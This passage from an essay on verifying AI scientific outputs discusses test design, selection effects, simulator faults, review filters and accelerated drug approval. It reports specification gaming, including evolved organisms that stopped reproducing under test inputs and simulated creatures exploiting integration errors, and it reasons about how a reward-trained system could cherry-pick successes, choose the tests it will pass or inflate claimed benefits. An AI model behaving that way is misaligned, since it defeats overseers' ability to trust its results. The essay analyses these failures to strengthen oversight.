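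Nobody has a good explanation for the high exponents. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, which the simple theory ignores, should reduce the charge of large spheres and push the exponent below one third. They therefore don't seem to explain the high values, although the rise in the exponents with pressure would suggest them as a cause. The team's description of the effect also changed. In an earlier talk, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues announced a new scaling law with a single exponent of 0.74. That law could have been badly wrong if another group had used it at a lower pressure.

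In a later experiment from the same laboratory, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*) watched small clusters of spheres stay orderly for seconds at a time and then suddenly become disordered. In a cluster of three, the spheres bobbed up and down together about 14.6 times a second, with an additional motion at about half that rate. Simulations reproduced the additional motion only if the forces between spheres were unequal. This supports the unequal forces and the wake explanation. The experiment provides little evidence about how charge or screening changes with size, because the spheres in each cluster were nearly identical.

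### Should consistency checks count?

The gluon result should be fully accepted. It is a claim about what a theory implies, so a proof can settle it, as with integer multiplication. The physicists checked the proof without relying on the model. It would have been better if the first people to check it had not been co-authors, two of whom worked for OpenAI.

In the dust study, the agreement between the masses makes it unlikely that the networks divided up the forces badly, and the simulation makes it unlikely that the exponents are an artifact of the analysis. But all five experiments used the same type of apparatus and the same tracking method, so one fault could have affected them all, as the loose cable did for the neutrinos. The paper appeared in the journal *PNAS*, and Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) reports that it won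 one of the journal's six annual prizes. This suggests that other scientists take the paper seriously, but it does not replace a second measurement.

The old rule also had weak support from the start, because its derivation assumes a uniform plasma without collisions, and the spheres floated where the plasma changes sharply with height. The checks therefore seem sufficient for physicists to stop relying on the exponent of one third in these conditions, but not to replace it with 0.80.

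The claim leads to a novel prediction. The five experiments used only pressures of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.20 pascals. If the exponent rises with pressure, it should be below 0.30 at 0.5 pascals and above 0.80 at 1.5, whereas the simple theory gives one third at both. The Emory chamber can already reach these pressures. Ideally, another laboratory would do the experiment and measure the charges without the three networks. Charge changes steeply with height, so the laboratory would have to compare large and small spheres at the same height, which is difficult because heavier spheres float lower.

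## Can a false claim pass the test?

Successful predictions at new pressures would be good evidence for the Emory group's rising exponent. But false claims sometimes lead to successful predictions, and not only through luck. The prediction may not depend on the part of the claim that breaks the law, or someone may have picked it from many that failed. A wrong law may give the right answer in the case tested, or the test may be faulty.

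### A prediction that belongs to another claim

Suppose an AI system designs an electric motor and claims that its windings, made of a new alloy, have unusually low resistance and that the motor puts out more energy than it takes in. Engineers expect the casing to reach 60 °C after an hour. The system predicts 40 °C, because lower resistance means less heat. Someone runs the motor for an hour and measures 40 °C.

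The prediction was on record, surprising and correct. But it came entirely from the claim about the alloy, so it gives no reason to think that the motor creates energy.

Philosophers call this the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation traces the problem to the simple view that evidence supports any hypothesis that implies that evidence. If a hypothesis $H$ implies the evidence $E$, then so does "$H$ and $X$", whatever $X$ is. Lakatos admitted that his definition of progress had this gap, since someone could make a theory look progressive by adding unrelated predictions. He wanted additions to be connected with the theory "more intimately than by mere conjunction".

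On the Bayesian view, evidence supports a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Let $H$ be the claim about the alloy, $X$ the claim that the motor creates energy, and $E$ the reading of 40 °C. Suppose that $H$ starts with a probability of 20% and $X$ with 1 in 10,000, and that $X$ has no bearing on $H$ or on the temperature. The casing is certain to read 40 °C if $H$ is true and has a 5% chance of doing so if $H$ is false.

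| | $H$ (alloy) | $H$ and $X$ | $X$ (energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 20% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| Probability after the test | 83% | 0.0083% | 0.01% |
| Ratio of the two | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Difference, in percentage points | 63 | 0.0063 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 4.2 | 1 |

The reading makes the combined claim four times as probable, so in the Bayesian sense it does support it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, prove that this happens whenever $E$ supports $H$ and adding $X$ to $H$ makes $E$ no more or less probable. They also prove that the combined claim gets less support than $H$ alone, if one measures support by the difference or by the likelihood ratio. The difference shrinks by a simple factor:

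$$P(H \wedge X \mid E) - P(H \wedge X) = P(X \mid H)\,\big[P(H \mid E) - P(H)\big].$$

If one measures support by the ratio instead, the two get the same amount. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013), a post on the Error Statistics blog, agrees with the philosopher Clark Glymour that a smaller boost hardly solves the real problem. For a supervisor, though, the last column of the table matters most, because it shows that the probability that the motor creates energy is still 1 in 10,000.

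When a prediction fails, the difference in the formula is negative. Multiplying it by $P(X \mid H)$ brings it closer to zero, so the padded claim loses less probability than the plain one. *Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori, 2010) discusses this version of the problem. Penalising a system by how much its claims lose in failed tests would therefore reward it for padding them.

The remedy is to require a prediction that depends on the violation. To check this, people can delete the part of the claim that breaks the law and derive the prediction again. If the prediction still follows, its success doesn't support the violation. Schurz (2020) builds a similar demand into the definition of support in *Tacking by Conjunction, Genuine Confirmation and Bayesian Convergence*, where evidence "genuinely" confirms a claim only if it raises the probability of the parts that go beyond the evidence.

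The system could get around this check by adding that any motor that creates energy also keeps its casing at 40 °C, which would make the prediction depend on the violation. Logic alone can't prevent this, because the assumption "if $h$, then $e$" lets any hypothesis $h$ imply any result $e$. People therefore need a reason from outside the system to believe this link between the violation and the prediction. They have such a reason to expect that a motor that creates energy could keep running after someone unplugs it, because it could drive a generator that powers it if its surplus is larger than the generator's losses. The check is harder to apply to a neural network or a single number, because nobody can delete one part and see what still follows.

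### Showing only the successes

Suppose a system makes 100 false claims, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. On average five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

If the system presents one of its successes and omits the other 99 claims, that success is almost no evidence. A system that makes only false claims could show such a success 99.4% of the time, so the true likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.994, or about 1.006, rather than the 1/0.05 = 20 that a reader will assume. The same is true if the system derives 100 unrelated predictions from one false claim and shows only the best.

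Retesting successful claims on fresh data makes accepting a false one much less likely. The chance that at least one of the 100 false claims passes two independent tests is 22%, and for three tests it is 1.2%. Testers can also make the first test stricter. If each false claim has only a 0.05% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 5%. But to choose the right threshold, testers must know there were 100 claims, so they need a complete record of what the system tried.

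*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) gives a good example of such a record. The paper introduces Synthetic Universes, a benchmark in which an AI agent looks for the laws of simulated worlds. Chauhan fixed the list of runs in advance, kept every attempt, and allowed a second attempt only when a run had broken down before giving an answer. The record also separates wrong answers from answers that the grading software could not read and from runs that crashed. Otherwise, a system could seem to improve because its hardest runs had crashed.

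A public register can't show what a system tried before registering a prediction. If a test uses a public database, the system can run it privately for 100 claims and register only the five that pass. Every registered prediction will then succeed. Selection can also happen when nobody hides anything. If 100 laboratories each register and test one false claim, about five will succeed, and most people will hear only about those five.

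### The right prediction from the wrong law

In Synthetic Universes, the agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Code, received a table of measurements with neutral variable names and had to report an equation. Each kind of world came in two versions, one with the familiar law and one with an altered law. Chauhan graded every equation twice. An equation passed on prediction if it correctly forecast how the recorded motion continued and what would happen from a new starting point. It counted as recovering the law if it had nearly the same form as the equation that generated the data.

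Chauhan planned 60 runs but reports grades for only 22, of which 20 were in altered worlds:

| World | Altered law | Passed on prediction | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force grows as $x^{1.3}$ instead of $x$ | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force falls as $r^{-2.3}$ instead of $r^{-2}$ | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force grows as $v^{1.6}$ instead of $v$ | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Extra force at larger angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
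| Conservation | Design under review | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Coupling | Design under review | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Six of the eight equations that predicted successfully were the wrong law, though one of the six came from the conservation world, which was itself faulty.

Four of the six were in the drag world. In one of these runs, the agent's analysis favoured an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported ordinary drag, with an exponent of 1, because it was simpler. That claim passed both prediction tests, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. Drag slows objects under either law, so the two sets of paths look alike. A test at higher speeds would have distinguished the laws. If both give the same force at one speed, at ten times that speed the force is 10 times as strong under ordinary drag and $10^{1.6}$, or about 40,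 times as strong under the true law.

The gravity world had the same exponent as the invented beads, and one agent found it the way the bead researchers might have. It noticed that the nearest point of the orbit was moving, ruled out an exponent of 2, and arrived at about 2.30. Yet three of the four agents that recovered this law failed on prediction. Chauhan suggests that small errors in their other numbers may have built up over several orbits. For instance, a 1% error in the period puts a body 36° out of place after ten orbits, so a test of its position at that point can reject a correct law. It would be better to test how far the nearest point advances per orbit, because the error in the period does not build up in that measurement.

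These numbers are small and come from a single type of agent. Only two graded runs were in familiar worlds, which is too few to tell whether agents did worse in the altered worlds because they expected the familiar law.

A larger study with real data found a similar gap. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on SciLaws-Bench, their set of 118 problems from six disciplines. They scored each proposed formula on how well it fitted data the model had not seen, and on its *scientific validity*, the share of requirements drawn from the research literature that the formula met. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in only 53.6% of cases (counting ties as half), barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even when the difference in fit was large, the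 figure was only 66.4%.

In a problem about how gold captures neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula, but it included a second peak, near 47 electronvolts, that the data do not contain. In another problem, GPT-5.4-mini tried six types of formula on measurements related to the structure of the proton. All six fitted about equally well, but their predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02 at the far end of the test range, about three times as far out as the data the model had seen.

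As with the beads, the remedy is to test the rival laws where their predictions differ most. A validity score like the one in SciLaws-Bench can't replace that test for an output that breaks a law, because the score's requirements come from accepted science. A correct output that overturned one of those requirements would lose marks.

Testers can only compare rival laws that somebody has thought of, and a law that nobody has written down may give the same results at every point they test. This does little harm while people use the accepted law only within the tested range, but it is a good reason not to trust an explanation merely because its formula works, as with Eulig's muons and electrons.

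### When the tester is at fault

A claim can also pass because the test is broken. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolution as a search method. A computer makes random changes to a population of designs, scores them, and keeps the best. In one story from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to learn to swim. Some moved through the water at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

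Their energy came from a rounding-off of time. Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances in steps of length $h$ and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a weight on a spring with position $x$, velocity $v$ and rate of oscillation $\omega$, one step gives

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x.$$

The energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$, and substituting the new values gives

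$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2).$$

Every step therefore adds some energy, and a movement ten times as fast gains a hundred times as much per step. Over 100 steps, the energy grows by 1% if $\omega h$ is 0.01, which is easy to overlook, and nearly triples if $\omega h$ is 0.1.

Other simulators had different faults. One used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computation. The creatures evolved to have very few cells and sank slightly into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out again, which made them vibrate and drift along. In another project, a program for braking aircraft on a carrier earned perfect scores almost immediately. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

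Repeating these tests would have confirmed the results every time. Fixing the fault may not be enough either. An evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point, so the physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Synthetic Universes provides a recent case in which the fault worked against the agents. In the conservation world, they repeatedly found that $sv^2$ stayed constant to within numerical precision, although the simulator was not supposed to conserve it. Chauhan left these runs in the totals but drew no conclusions from them about the agents.

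One remedy is a second simulator, written by other people with a different numerical method. A quicker check for errors like the one in Sims's simulator is to halve the time step, which roughly halves the rate at which false energy appears but leaves a real effect unchanged.

A simulator can only work out the consequences of the laws programmed into it. If a design breaks one of those laws and still succeeds in the simulation, the program probably has a fault, and a second simulator with the same law built in cannot show that nature behaves differently. A claim against such a law therefore needs a physical test. That test needs to be repeated with other equipment, because physical equipment can also be faulty, as OPERA's loose cable showed.

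### Who should choose the tests?

All four problems get worse if the system benefits from having its claims accepted and also chooses the tests. Suppose there are 20 possible tests of a false claim, and it would pass only one. If an outsider picks a test at random, the claim has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If a true claim would pass every test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 20. But if the system knows which test the false claim will pass and picks that one, a pass is certain whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The experiment and its result may be the same in both cases. Deborah Mayo's warning about fits that were guaranteed in advance therefore applies to choosing the test as well as to building the claim.

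If developers reward a system when people accept its claims, training will favour whatever gets claims accepted, so a false claim can pass the test without any deliberate deception. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His software measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to speed themselves up only some of the time, so many of them still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast they reproduced in the normal environment.

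An outsider should therefore choose the decisive tests after the claim is on record. The system should first commit to a prediction for every case in some range, and the outsider should then pick cases from that range at random. A false claim that would pass half of the possible tests has only about a 3% chance of passing five picked this way.

People who believe in the old law are good candidates to choose the test, since they have a reason to look for cases where the claim will fail. But they might also choose a test that is unfair to a correct claim, such as a forecast over many orbits. The system, or the people who speak for it, should therefore be able to object that the claim does not imply the proposed result, but only before the test, because an objection made afterwards would be an excuse.

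Excluding the system altogether would be wasteful, because it may be the best source on where the old law fails. In the second part of SciLaws-Bench, models chose their own measurements in simulated worlds whose laws were altered versions of published formulas. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the problems. The models were worse at choosing among their own answers. GPT-5.5 measured a simulated record of carbon dioxide in the air, fitted both an exponential and a quadratic curve, and submitted the quadratic, although the hidden law was exponential. On the real data, Huang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose the best of five formulas from its separate attempts. In 60% of cases, a formula it rejected was at least as good in both fit and validity, and better in one of them.

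It is reasonable for the system to suggest some tests and for outsiders to add others. In the bead experiment, the system might propose measuring the advance of the nearest point at 11 cm, where its amendment predicts 70° per orbit. A sceptic could agree to this and ask for a second run with half as much charge on the bead. In that run, the advance should fall from about 68° to about 30° if the bead is disturbing the charge on the sphere, but stay at 70° if the amendment is correct.

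## What if the check is too slow, too costly or impossible?

A laboratory could film the beads at 44 cm, and again with half the charge, in a few weeks. Other checks would take decades, cost billions or injure people. Under the rule for AI outputs, people should not act on a violation until its prediction has passed, so if the violation is correct, they go without the benefits for as long as the check takes. Their options depend on the obstacle.

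### Waiting for instruments

Physicists took 26 years, from 1930 to 1956, to detect the neutrino that Wolfgang Pauli had proposed, because nearly all neutrinos pass straight through any detector. They needed a source that produced enormous numbers of neutrinos, and nobody built a nuclear reactor until 1942. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime, in 1916, and the LIGO observatory first detected one 99 years later, in September 2015. That wave changed the length of LIGO's 4-km arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

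Physicists had evidence before those 99 years were over, though. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars that orbit each other every 7.75 hours. One of them sends out radio pulses so regular that they work as a clock. According to general relativity, the pair loses energy by giving off gravitational waves, and the time per orbit should shorten by about 76 millionths of a second each year. Newton's theory does not predict this shortening. By the end of 1978 Taylor and colleagues had used an existing radio telescope to measure a shortening that agreed with Einstein's theory.

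A claim that breaks a law may well have a consequence of this sort that is easier to check. Before concluding that a check is out of reach, people can ask the AI system to list every prediction on which its claim and the law differ, with a rough time and cost for testing each one. The easier check may test less of the claim. The neutron stars lost energy at the predicted rate, but nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly.

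Sometimes every testable consequence of a claim is expensive to check. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect this to become the main limit on AI in science, because AI makes hypotheses almost free to produce but lowers the cost of testing them much less. Programs can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make a crystal and measure it to test a prediction. Testing a new theory in particle physics may require time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, which took years to build and which many other groups want to use.

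### Trials on patients, and on the only planet

In medicine, the cost of checking has been rising. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring one new drug to market. They also cite Eroom's law, the observation that this cost doubles about every nine years after adjusting for inflation. A molecule proposed by an AI system today may need a decade of trials. More money would not remove all of the delay, since a claim about five-year survival takes at least five years to test.

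Trials also need volunteers, who are in short supply. AI could worsen this shortage by finding treatments that suit narrower groups of patients. Each trial would then have fewer people to recruit from and would take longer to enrol enough for a clear result.

Some tests would do harm. Nobody could ethically have told thousands of people to smoke to see how many got lung cancer. Instead, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill wrote to British doctors in 1951 to ask how much they smoked, then tracked deaths among those who replied. About 40,000 did, and by 1954 heavier smokers were already dying of lung cancer at higher rates than lighter smokers. This was a real test, because the deaths had not yet happened when the doctors answered. But the doctors had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, and the statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some inherited trait might cause both the smoking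 and the cancer. Researchers needed other kinds of evidence to make that explanation implausible. Tomašev and colleagues make the general point that the old medical records AI systems search contain correlations, and that inferring a new treatment's effects from these requires further assumptions.

Checking is harder still when people can make a decision only once. Suppose an AI system contradicts the accepted climate models and says that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth without weakening the monsoon. The only full test would be to do it. Volcanoes do something similar, however. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, James Hansen and colleagues published a forecast that the resulting haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree Celsius by late 1992, and it did. People could test the AI system on its forecast of the effects of the next large eruption.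 A correct forecast would support the claim about the monsoon but not settle it, because a haze that lasts two years may not have the same effects as one that people maintain for fifty.

### Experts run out of time

Of the obstacles to checking, AI has most quickly worsened the shortage of people who can judge its work. Sky News Arabia reports that a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let the two models choose a topic and write a draft together. The models finished within hours, and people then spent weeks checking the calculations. The researcher is unnamed, so this is only an anecdote, but better documented cases resemble it.

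In *AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026), a physicist describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each to write a paper, section by section, on a problem in string theory. Claude's was perhaps as good as a talented student's master's thesis after six months of work. ChatGPT's was much better and became a solid draft after more exchanges, but the physicist and others were still checking its equations. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a counterexample that models helped to find for a question about AdaBoost, a machine learning method. Asking the models to criticise their own solution removed some false claims but not all the errors. People took longer to review the argument than to produce it with the models, mainly because the models' write-up had gaps and ambiguities.

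When an AI system runs a whole study, checking everything may be impossible. One experiment in *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) produced 4,632 files, including 627 programs and 605 tables of data. The researchers did not verify every output line by line, but they listed the steps they had checked themselves. They also used a second family of models for some checks. Claude had written the instructions for those checks and selected the accompanying material, and the researchers concede that the checks were not independent in those respects.

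Whole fields can also lack the time to check new work. According to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual increase in the previous two decades was 8%. One physicist guessed that the science in many of the new papers was "probably pretty solid", but nobody has time to read them all. In mathematics, Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* predicts that people will need years to sort through the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October.

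### Filtering what experts have to read

Experts can't read everything, so they need a filter to select what they review. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built one called OSVerify, described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They consider it worse to discard a right solution than to let a wrong one through, because a wrong one takes up some of an expert's time, but people may never find out that a discarded one was right. They therefore limit the share of right solutions that the filter may discard, and within that limit try to discard as many wrong ones as possible.

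OSVerify separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and each of those into two again. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in every part.
2. For each suspected error, a model rereads the problem and the full solution and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution invalid. It does this 16 times.
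3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times. They used fairly weak models as checkers to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. When each method could discard at most 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting did, averaged over three sets of mathematical problems. Training the model that judges the errors raised the reduction to 57%. With GPT-5-mini and no such training, the published scores imply an average reduction of about 35%.

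What this means for the experts depends on how rare right solutions are. If a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the filter discards a share $t$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the right ones, the number that experts have to read for each right one they receive is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p\,(1-f)}.$$

Suppose one solution in 100 is right and the filter discards 5% of the right ones. The scores for gpt-oss-120b then give these figures:

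| Filter | Solutions read per right one, competition problems (Putnam100) | Solutions read per right one, research problems (FirstProof-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Voting | 65 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 32 | 45 |
| OSVerify with trained judge | 12 | 40 |

The figure of 12 may overstate how well the filter works. In the competition set, people wrote the official solutions used as right answers and AI models wrote the wrong ones, so a trained judge could have learned to tell them apart by style. Training helped much less on the research problems, where people had labelled both right and wrong solutions. Nie and colleagues also chose the score thresholds using the same right solutions they used to measure the results, so a filter with thresholds set in advance might do somewhat worse.

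With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found an error that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a paper on a famous number theory conjecture.

All of this was mathematics, and none of it measured how the filter treats outputs that break an accepted rule. Such an output nearly always contains a step that looks like a serious error because it contradicts the rule. Early in 2026, a filter applied to the gluon paper might have flagged its nonzero amplitudes as an error, because the accepted value was zero. The 5% limit on discarding correct solutions applies to ordinary ones, and the filter could discard a far higher share of correct outputs that break a rule. Supervisors could estimate that share by running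 the filter on corrections to accepted rules that have since proved right, reworded so that it does not recognise them.

### What a test is worth

Even when people can run a test, it may not be worth the expense or the wait. Suppose an AI output has a 10% chance of being right. Using it would gain 100 if it is right and lose 50 if it is wrong. Suppose also that 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones would pass the available test.

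| What people do | Average result if the output is right | Average result if it is wrong | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it untested | 100 | −50 | −35 |
| Test it, and use it if it passes | 90 | −2.5 | 6.75 |
| The same, but the delay halves the benefit | 45 | −2.5 | 2.25 |

The last two figures exclude the cost of the test. If one unit is $10 million, a quick test is worth at most $67.5 million, and one so slow that half the benefit is gone when the result arrives is worth at most $22.5 million.

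In this example, a lack of time to test is a reason to reject the output, although people in a hurry tend to treat it as a reason to go ahead. If the delay destroyed more than three quarters of the benefit, the test would no longer be worth running, but using the output untested would still lose 35 on average. Using it untested produces a gain on average only when the chance that it is right exceeds one third, and does better than the slow test only when that chance exceeds 46%.

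A test can also be too weak to act on. Let $p$ be the chance that the output is right, $B$ the benefit if it is, and $C$ the cost if it is not. If right outputs pass with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then using whatever passes is better than rejecting everything only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{(1-p)\,C}{p\,B}.$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is 18 for this test. The right-hand side is 4.5, so the test is more than enough. If the delay halved the benefit, the right-hand side would double to 9, and the test would still be enough.

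A 10% chance of being right is generous for an output that contradicts a well-tested law. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side rises to about 5,000. Three independent passes at 18 each multiply to 5,832, which is just enough. But such an output is so rarely right that testing gains only 0.001 on average, before subtracting the cost of the tests. This gives physicists a fair reason not to build every perpetual-motion machine proposed to them.

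The calculation is easy to abuse, however. If the claimed benefit were a million instead of 100, using the output untested would appear to gain 50 on average, even at odds of 1 in 10,000. A system that gains when its outputs are accepted may learn to claim benefits that large, so people have to estimate both the benefit and the odds themselves.

### Can a forecast replace the experiment?

If AI models could predict the results of experiments, people might skip the slow ones. *SciPredict*, published in 2026, tested this ability with 405 questions based on recently reported experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The best models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%.

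The experts, though, could usually tell which questions they could answer. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought an outcome was predictable without the experiment, and about 5% of the time when they did not. If every question fell into one of those two groups, the experts must have thought about a fifth of them were predictable. The models were about equally confident whether right or wrong. Giving them relevant background information improved their predictions a little, but background they produced themselves made their predictions worse.

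The models' scores may already be out of date. Understanding AI reports that leading models solved about 60% of the physics problems in TheoPhysEval in preliminary results presented in September, and that GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of them at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. But those problems test whether a model can work out what an accepted theory implies. The result of an experiment can depend on things that no theory yet describes, so a model that excels at the physics problems may still be poor at predicting experiments. Even a much higher score on SciPredict would be of limited use to a supervisor if the models still could not distinguish their good predictions from their bad ones.

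Outputs that break a law raise a further problem, because a model that has learned from the scientific literature will mostly predict what the accepted law predicts. Asked about the beads at 44 cm, it would probably predict a period ratio of 8. That answer only repeats the old law, so it has no bearing on whether the law fails here. An expert who feels sure of the outcome is often relying on the same law.

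Forecasts can still help people choose what to test. Suppose a forecaster endorses 60% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 2, well below the 4.5 that the example requires, and using every output it endorsed would lose an average of 7.5 per output judged. But 18% of the endorsed outputs are right, compared with 10% of all outputs, so the slow test is worth 6.1 per endorsed output, compared with 2.25 for an output picked at random. If only endorsed outputs are tested, 40% of the right ones never get a test. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations in the same way, to filter ideas but not as equal to an experiment.

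Forecasts also help with interpreting the result if people record them before the test. If experts who trust the old law all expect a ratio of 8 and the laboratory measures 9.8, nobody can claim afterwards that the law implied 9.8 all along.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Another approach is to speed up the experiments. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots mix the samples and measure them, and the software analyses the results and chooses the next experiment. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) describe such laboratories as a way to shorten the cycle from experiment to decision. In the example, suppose automation made the slow test so much faster that the delay reduced the benefit by only a tenth instead of half. The test would then be worth 5.85 instead of 2.25, so paying up to 3.6 more per output for the faster version would make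 sense.

But robots do not speed up the processes they measure. Contropiano's *Come l'IA sta rimodellando la scoperta in matematica e fisica* (2026) points out that prototype "AI scientists" still have to mix reagents, grow cells, wait for reactions and deal with noisy data. Automation helps most when a claim needs hundreds of short experiments. It would have done little to speed up the detection of the neutrino, and it cannot shorten a five-year survival trial.

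A robot laboratory also has one machine propose, test and judge a claim, which the rule is meant to prevent. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the X-ray data and argued in 2024 that none of these was a new material. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a known compound, in which different atoms share the same sites at random, for a new one in which they are ordered. The robots had made the powders, but the critics disputed the software's identification of them. A robot laboratory can run the test of an AI output, but people outside it should set the pass mark, get the raw measurements and analyse some of them with other software.

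### What to do in the meantime

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers treat an AI contribution as provisional until they have examined it, then record a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer it. Researchers accept a contribution for a stated use, so an idea can be good enough for a discussion but not for a paper. If they defer it, they write down what evidence is missing and when they will look again. How thorough the examination should be depends on what is at stake, how well the researchers know the field and how easily they could change course later. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not yet shown that this process improves decisions.

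For an output that breaks a law and is still waiting for its test, there are four main policies:

| Policy | What people may do with the output | When it beats doing nothing, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nothing | Never, since it is doing nothing |
| Hold as a hypothesis | Investigate it, but build nothing on it | When a worthwhile test may become available |
| Use only where reversible | Apply it where they can undo the effects | When a wrong output costs less than about 11 before they undo it |
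| Accept provisionally | Apply it generally while the test runs | When a wrong output costs less than about 5.6 during the wait |

The last two limits come from the same numbers as before. Reversible use gains an average of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ from right outputs, so it is worthwhile only if 0.9 times the loss from a wrong output is less than 10. Provisional acceptance keeps the half of the benefit that would be lost during a slow test, which is worth $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ on average, so its limit is half as large. If the loss from a wrong output exceeds that limit, people do better to run the test and wait.

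Holding an output as a hypothesis is nearly always better than rejecting it, because doing so takes little effort and keeps the record of what would settle the matter. But people may forget that it is only a hypothesis. If someone uses it to choose a measurement and others cite that measurement, several results can end up depending on a claim that nobody has tested. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the checks still to be done *verification debt* and suggest mapping which later claims rest on which unchecked ones.

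Reversible use requires that people can both notice when the output is wrong and stop using it. If an AI system recommends an unorthodox setting for a factory's cooling system, the operators can try it on one line, watch the temperature and change it back. But a doctor who prescribes a drug that does nothing may never find out, because some patients would recover and others would die with or without it. The doctor could stop prescribing it at any time but has no reason to, so that drug needs a controlled trial.

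### The record of accelerated approval

The United States has tried the fourth policy on a large scale. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under pressure to get treatments to people with AIDS, created a route called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In cancer this is often tumour shrinkage. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they do not.

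*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) tracked 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a cancer drug. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%).

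The gap between 29 and 20 arose because a drug could be "confirmed" without anyone showing either of those things. Of the 48 conversions in the study, 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died, which is often a surrogate itself. In such cases, a second indirect measurement replaced the result patients cared about. For an AI output, this is like accepting the bead amendment after another run at 11 cm because the run at 44 cm was too much trouble.

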